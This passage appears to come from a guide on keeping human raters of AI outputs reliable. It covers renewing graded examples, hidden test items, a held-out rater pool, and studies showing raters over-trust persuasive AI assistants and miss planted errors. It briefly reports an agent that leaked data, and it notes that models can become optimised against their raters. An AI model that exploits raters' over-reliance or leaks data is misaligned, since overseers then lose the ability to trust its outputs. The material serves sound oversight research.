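Developers can keep renewing the examples by looking for new failures in users' complaints and incident reports, and by giving experts more time than raters get to read a few outputs. They can also pay people to look for replies that trained raters wrongly accept. Each new kind of failure needs its own examples at several severity levels. Developers should also include it among the hidden items before raters have practised on it, to measure how many of these failures raters would have missed.

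How often raters need fresh examples depends on how fast the model changes. In the job-interview study, Zhang and Esposito estimate that an evaluation becomes uninformative after about five weeks, because the agent's reliability shifted even between recorded updates. They call the figure imprecise, and it applies to one product. It is better to introduce fresh examples with each new version of the model than on a fixed schedule.

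Renewing the graded examples can't reveal a failure that nobody has found. It may also speed up the problem it is meant to solve, if the developer uses the retrained raters' judgements to train the next model. Keeping a separate group of raters whose judgements are never used to train the model would at least give the developer a measure that the model has not been optimised against.

AI assistance may help raters find failures they would otherwise overlook, depending on what it shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that raters checked facts in model outputs more accurately with an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*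 (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having raters.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes cases that show how AI assistance can mislead raters. In one, all three raters who worked alone chose the correct option. Three others saw the question broken into smaller ones, with the AI's answers, and all chose the wrong option, although they generally took longer. The researchers picked such cases because the assistance had an unusually large effect, so the cases don't show how often assistance misleads raters. In another case, a closer reading found that the agent had leaked data, as the AI had claimed. The raters had at first seemed to have trusted a false alarm, apparently because the reference label recorded something else.

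Expert raters don't reliably catch an AI assistant's mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct AI rating (17%).

For the meal-box plan, an assistant could show the price, the costs and the lines they come from, and let the rater work out what they imply and whether the reply says so. Raters could record a first judgement before seeing this. The developer can then test the arrangement with hidden items where the assistant is wrong, for example by making it omit the delivery cost. If raters with the assistant catch fewer of these defects than raters without it, they have stopped reading the plan.

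Jain, Bridgers and colleagues also found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. One way to do this is to accept the AI's rating when it is confident and send the remaining outputs to people. Raters would then see fewer outputs, with a different base rate of failures and probably a larger share of difficult cases. The developer would therefore have to measure the raters' hit and false-alarm rates again.
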